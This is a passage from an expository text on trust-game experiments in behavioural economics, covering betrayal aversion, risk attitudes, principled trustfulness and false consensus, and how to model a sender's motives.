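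| Senders who sent all $10 | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

Cox says that a sender trusts only if she sends more than she would give away outright. On average, senders passed $2.34 more than people gave away outright (p = 0.01), so by this standard trust accounts for 39% of what senders passed.

This division is less exact than it looks. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that Cox compared different groups of people and that his method assumes the motives add up, which they may not. Suppose a pure altruist in the minigame values the trustee's money at a = 0.2 and thinks that 40% of trustees share. She goes In, because she needs q to be only 1/4. Without her altruism she would need 1/2 and stay Out, and she would also stay Out without any prospect of a return. Her choice depends on both motives, so no meaningful fraction of it can be attributed to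 trust.

The $2.34 may also reflect motives other than expected profit. A sender who would feel rude distrusting someone has that reason to send only when the other player can return money, so her politeness counts as trust in Cox's comparison. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each group had about 30 pairs. *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity* (2023) is a registered plan to replicate and extend the experiment.

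### Is trusting a gamble?

If going In is a gamble on the trustee, people who tolerate more risk should go In more often. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, tested this with 204 senders at the University of Mannheim. They measured each sender's attitude to risk with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, making the riskier one gradually more attractive. Senders who switched to the riskier lottery earlier were more tolerant of risk.

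Each sender also played one of four versions of the investment game, either before or after the lottery choices. In two versions the trustee was a person, and some senders saw what trustees had returned in Berg and colleagues' experiment. In the other two, a computer drew the return from the same data. The computer's share went to nobody in one of these versions and to a passive person in the other.

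Average investments were similar, between 4.4 and 5.5 of the 10 units. But senders facing a person more often invested nothing or everything, while those facing a computer tended to invest about half. The table gives the percentage who invested at least 4 units.

| Attitude to risk | Person, no data shown | Person, data shown | Computer only | Computer, with a passive recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
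| Averse | 44% | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| Neutral | 67% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Seeking | 58% | 82% | 90% | 100% |

Risk-seeking senders were significantly more likely than risk-averse ones to invest at least 4 units when they played with computers. Houser and colleagues found no significant relationship when senders played with people, and they conclude that trust is not closely tied to risk attitudes.

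The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Risk-seeking senders also invested 4 units or more somewhat more often than risk-averse ones when the trustees were human, and the 100% in the table represents only six people. A relationship that is significant in one condition but not in another may still be the same in both. Houser and colleagues also found no simple correlation in any version. The pattern with computers appeared only when they sorted senders into three groups. They took the group boundaries from earlier work on lotteries, but they could have chosen others.

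Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found a weak link between risk-taking and trust in an experiment described below. Of the people who accepted a lottery, 73% also trusted a stranger, compared with 50% of those who refused it. The correlation was 0.24 and just missed statistical significance, but they calculated almost the same correlation from an earlier experiment by Laura Schechter. Risk attitudes probably explain a little of the variation in trust between senders, and other factors explain most of it.

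### Demanding better odds from a person

Betrayal aversion may affect whether senders trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) measured it in *Trust, risk and betrayal* by asking people what odds they would accept. Both players got $10 if the sender stayed Out. If she went In, a trustworthy trustee gave them $15 each, and an untrustworthy one took $22 and left her $8. A sender who cares only about her average earnings should go In if the chance of a good outcome is above (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or 0.29.

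Each sender stated the lowest chance of meeting a trustworthy trustee that she would accept, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser call her minimum acceptable probability. If the actual share of trustworthy trustees was at least that high, she went In with her partner, and otherwise she got $10. Her answer could not change the share, so she had no reason to misstate her minimum. Other participants answered the same question about a lottery with the sender's payoffs, or about a lottery that also gave a passive second person the trustee's payoffs.

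| | Lottery for herself only | Lottery that also pays another | Trustee decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people answering | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean chance demanded | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Median chance demanded | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The second lottery is the better comparison because any altruism or dislike of inequality still applies. People still demanded much better odds from a trustee than from this lottery. If the bad outcome feels to a sender like losing an extra x dollars, she needs at least a (2 + x)/(7 + x) chance of the good one. The 0.54 demanded from a trustee implies that x is about $3.90, and the 0.32 demanded from the lottery implies about $0.35. On this reading, betrayal is worse for her than bad luck by about $3.50, which is more than the $2 she loses in money.

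Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that other motives could produce the same gap. A sender may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or putting that stranger in an awkward position. They favour betrayal aversion because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had exploited their trust. But those experiments show only that people resent betrayal after it happens, not that they avoid trusting in order to prevent it.

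A more basic challenge is that the answers measure preferences only if they do not depend on the odds people expect to face. Polipciuc and Strobel (2021), in *Testing the elicitation procedure of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, registered an experiment to check this, and *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people demanded lower odds when their prospects were worse. Bohnet and Zeckhauser did not tell people the odds in any version. If senders expected better odds from trustees than from an unexplained lottery, they would have demanded better odds from trustees too, even with no fear of betrayal.

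People often treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) show theoretically, in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, that this alone could produce Bohnet and Zeckhauser's gap. They then ran an experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam. Some bet on the marking of a hidden card, some on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and some on which of three divisions of money a partner would choose as a trustee. For each bet, the experimenters found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered equally good.

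The students showed no more aversion to betting on trustees than on snacks, and less than on cards. But they responded less to differences in likelihood when betting on trustees. If the relationship is linear, a rise of ten percentage points in the likelihood of an event raised the value of a bet by about seven points for trustees and eight for snacks or cards. The experiment may understate betrayal aversion, though, because a student could also win €15 by betting that her partner would be selfish, and losing a side bet may not feel much like being betrayed.

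Experiments that ask for a simple choice also give conflicting results. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe a brain-imaging study in which people trusted a computer in 63% of trials and a human trustee in 49%, although another person received the trustee's payoff in both cases. Men accounted for the difference. Aimone and Houser varied how the uncertainty about trustees was resolved while holding the probability of betrayal fixed, and still found a substantial effect of betrayal aversion. But Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*, varied the payoffs in trust games and lotteries and found no sign that betrayal aversion guided the 839 participants' decisions.

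*Group identity and betrayal* (2022) reports betrayal aversion in a first experiment but none in a very similar one seven months later, which is a reason for caution about treating it as a fixed trait. A modeller who wants to include it could measure it in each person with *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, which pairs a trust game with an otherwise identical game of chance.

Betrayal aversion may also affect trustees. According to *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, the presence of betrayal-averse senders made trustees reciprocate more often, which offset some of the trust lost to senders' caution. A model that includes this trait only in the sender's utility would miss the effect.

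### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment set senders' beliefs about trustees. Each sender at Cornell University could keep $5 or give it to a trustee, who then received $20 and could either keep it all or return $10. The experimenters had already collected the trustees' choices and sorted most of the trustees into two pools, one in which 80% had returned money and one in which 46% had. They truthfully told each sender the percentage for her pool. She also decided whether to bet the $5 on a lottery with the same chance of winning $10.

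| Chance of getting $10 | Senders | Trusted the trustee | Accepted the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 70% | 78% |
| 46% | 35 | 54% | 29% |

At 46%, going In is worth $4.60 on average while staying Out is worth $5, so a sender who cares only about money and dislikes risk should refuse. Most senders refused the lottery, but more than half trusted a stranger even though the odds were below break-even. This conflicts with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's finding that the average sender demanded nearly twice the break-even odds.

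The odds affected trust less than they affected gambling, and the difference was statistically significant. The fall in trust from 70% to 54% was not statistically significant, but with 75 people that does not show that senders ignored the odds. Li and colleagues found a similarly weak response, although the chances here were known. The weaker response cannot explain why so many people trusted when the chance was 46%, because a sender who treats every chance as closer to one half than it is would still see 46% as below one half.

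*Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews two other experiments in which senders stated their own beliefs. In the first, they expected trustees to return money 45% of the time but would take a lottery only if the chance of winning was at least 62%. In the second, the figures were 59% and 75%. Based on each person's two answers, only 30% should have trusted, but 64% did in the first experiment and 56% in the second. Senders were also much too pessimistic, since 79% and 90% of trustees returned money.

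Fetchenhauer and Dunning call the motive principled trustfulness. They argue that refusing to trust a particular person amounts to questioning his character, which people feel they should not do. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) write in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* that people feel tense and uneasy when they signal distrust. In one experiment, over 60% of senders trusted when they already had a partner, but about 35% did when the experimenters would find them one only if they sent money.

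There are several rival explanations:

- The trustee in the Cornell experiment got nothing if the sender kept her $5, so she may have wanted to avoid leaving him with nothing. But Dunning and colleagues report that trust does not fall when the trustee starts with an equal amount.
- She may have wanted to increase the total amount of money. In another experiment, 57% of people trusted, 25% accepted a coin flip for the same stakes, and 28% accepted a coin flip that also gave another person the trustee's payoffs. The other person's gain made almost no difference.
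- She may have wanted to impress the experimenter. But making the decision completely private did not reduce trust, and making it hypothetical, when a good impression costs nothing, reduced it.

The coin-flip result is hard to reconcile with Cox's, because his senders gave away an average of $3.63 when nothing could come back. Adding a passive recipient also had little effect on lottery choices in Houser and colleagues' experiment and in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. Cox's senders may have given because giving was the only thing they had to decide. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite evidence that people give much less if they can decline to play the giving game. If that explains Cox's result, part of what he measured as concern for others may also be a feeling about what one ought to do.

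Dunning and colleagues published two studies in 2025, with 121 and 97 students. Each student played a trust game and a game that the researchers called a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players moved at the same time. The sender's payoffs were the same in both games. She could take a sure $5, or choose an option that gave her $10 if her partner cooperated and nothing if he did not.

| | Study 1: trust game | Study 1: simultaneous game | Study 2: trust game | Study 2: simultaneous game |
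|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky option | 63% | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| Average expected cooperation | 44% | 39% | 49% | 34% |

Expectations were slightly higher in the trust game, which explains some but not most of the difference. The students had trouble seeing that the games were alike. In pilot studies, people compared the trust game to doing someone a favour and the other game to poker or chess. These results fit a norm about trust better than a general concern for the partner's earnings, which should have operated in both games. The games differed in both their descriptions and their order of moves, so we cannot say which called up the norm. The studies come from the researchers who proposed the explanation, so an independent replication would strengthen it.

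Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that the norm can also explain why Bohnet and Zeckhauser found the opposite. A sender who states the odds she would accept sets terms before entering a relationship, and does not have to reject anyone in particular. This may be right, but it does not explain the brain-imaging study, in which people chose directly whether to trust and still preferred the computer. Perhaps they did not feel they were dealing with anyone in particular either, because they played 41 rounds against choices that strangers had made earlier.

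### When a sender judges others by herself

So far we have treated a sender's belief about trustees as separate from her preferences. Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso studied whether people infer others' trustworthiness from their own, as the MBA students in Sapienza and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Psychologists use the term "false consensus" for the tendency to overestimate how many people are like oneself.

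Such a link can be rational. A sender's own type adds nothing if she already knows what share of people are trustworthy, but otherwise it is a small piece of evidence about that share. If she thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely before considering her own type, Bayes' rule gives her the following estimates.

| What she knows | q if she would share | q if she would keep |
|---|---|---|
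| Only her own type | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Also that 4 of 10 trustees shared | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Also that 40 of 100 trustees shared | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The gap is large at first and almost disappears as she learns about other people. This suggests testing whether the consensus is really false by checking whether people who share and people who keep still disagree after seeing plenty of data.

The link can mislead a modeller who assumes that types and beliefs are independent. Suppose that 40% of people would share as trustees, that everyone cares only about money as a sender, and that each person knows only her own type. Those who would share have a q of 0.67 and go In, and the rest stay Out. A modeller who gives everyone the correct q of 0.4 can explain the 40% who go In only by assuming they have a taste for trusting worth at least 0.2 units. He would then predict that they still go In after the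 experimenter announces that 40% of trustees share, but all of them would stop.

It can also change the equilibrium. In the earlier guilt model with selfish senders, suppose each person, as a trustee, has a guilt sensitivity g of either 1.75 or zero. As before, he shares if gb is above 1, where b is his estimate of the sender's q.

If everyone knows that exactly half of people are guilt-averse, q can never exceed 1/2. Any sender who goes In must then have a q of exactly 1/2. That makes gb only 0.88, so the trustee keeps, and no equilibrium with trust exists.

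Now suppose nobody knows the share and everyone starts with the uniform prior above. The average chance that a trustee is guilt-averse is still one half, but guilt-averse senders now have a q of 0.67 and go In, while the others stay Out. A trustee who sees In knows his sender's q is 0.67, so gb is 1.17 and he shares if he is guilt-averse. Trust is now an equilibrium, although neither preferences nor the average prior has changed. The model is still an ordinary Bayesian game with a common prior. The definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium in the first section covers it, because that definition lets the probability of the other player's type depend on one's own, p(t′ | t).

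The Milan experiments found almost no correlation between trustees' own types and their estimates of what senders expected. This is only weak evidence against the link. In the example, before seeing the sender's move, a guilt-averse trustee would estimate the sender's q at 0.56 on average and a selfish one at 0.44. This 0.12 difference is a third of the difference between their estimates of how many people share, so a small experiment could easily miss it.

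False consensus also cannot explain the trust that Fetchenhauer and Dunning observed at odds of 46%, because their senders knew those odds. Explaining trust seems to require both beliefs and a feeling that one ought to trust.

### What to put in the sender's type

We can combine these results without estimating every motive separately. Let L be the lowest chance at which a sender would accept a lottery with the game's payoffs, including those for another person. L then reflects her attitude to risk and any concern for the other's earnings. Let n be how much lower a chance she would accept from a trustee than from the lottery. She goes In if

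q + n > L.

A norm against showing distrust makes n positive, and betrayal aversion makes it negative. In the first of the two experiments that Dunning and colleagues review, a sender with the average answers had a q of 0.45 and an L of 0.62 (from a lottery that paid only her), so she would need an n above 0.17 to trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's averages imply an n of −0.22 (0.32 − 0.54), so an estimate from one procedure is a poor guide to another. The positive estimate is probably the better starting point for most trust experiments, because they give the sender a partner and ask for a direct decision.

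The evidence most strongly supports including q in the type, and q should depend on what the sender would do as a trustee. Engelmann and colleagues also found that beliefs are a key driver of trust. The second component should be n, which probably varies between people. At 46% odds, 31% of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's senders trusted but refused the lottery, and 6% took the lottery but did not trust. At 80%, the figures were 15% and 23%, although some of these people may have chosen carelessly. Differences in L matter less for trust than one might expect, so a modeller with little data could give everyone the same L.

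An experimenter can measure all three by asking each sender for her belief, offering her the matched lottery, and observing whether she trusts at several announced values of q. Bellucci (2022), in *A Model of Trust*, instead uses a single parameter to generate different attitudes to trust, then examines how loss aversion and expectations change behaviour. A small dataset may support only one parameter. But if the experimenter records only In or Out, an optimist and a sender who feels obliged to trust will look the same, and the model will not predict which of them stops trusting after learning that most trustees keep the money.
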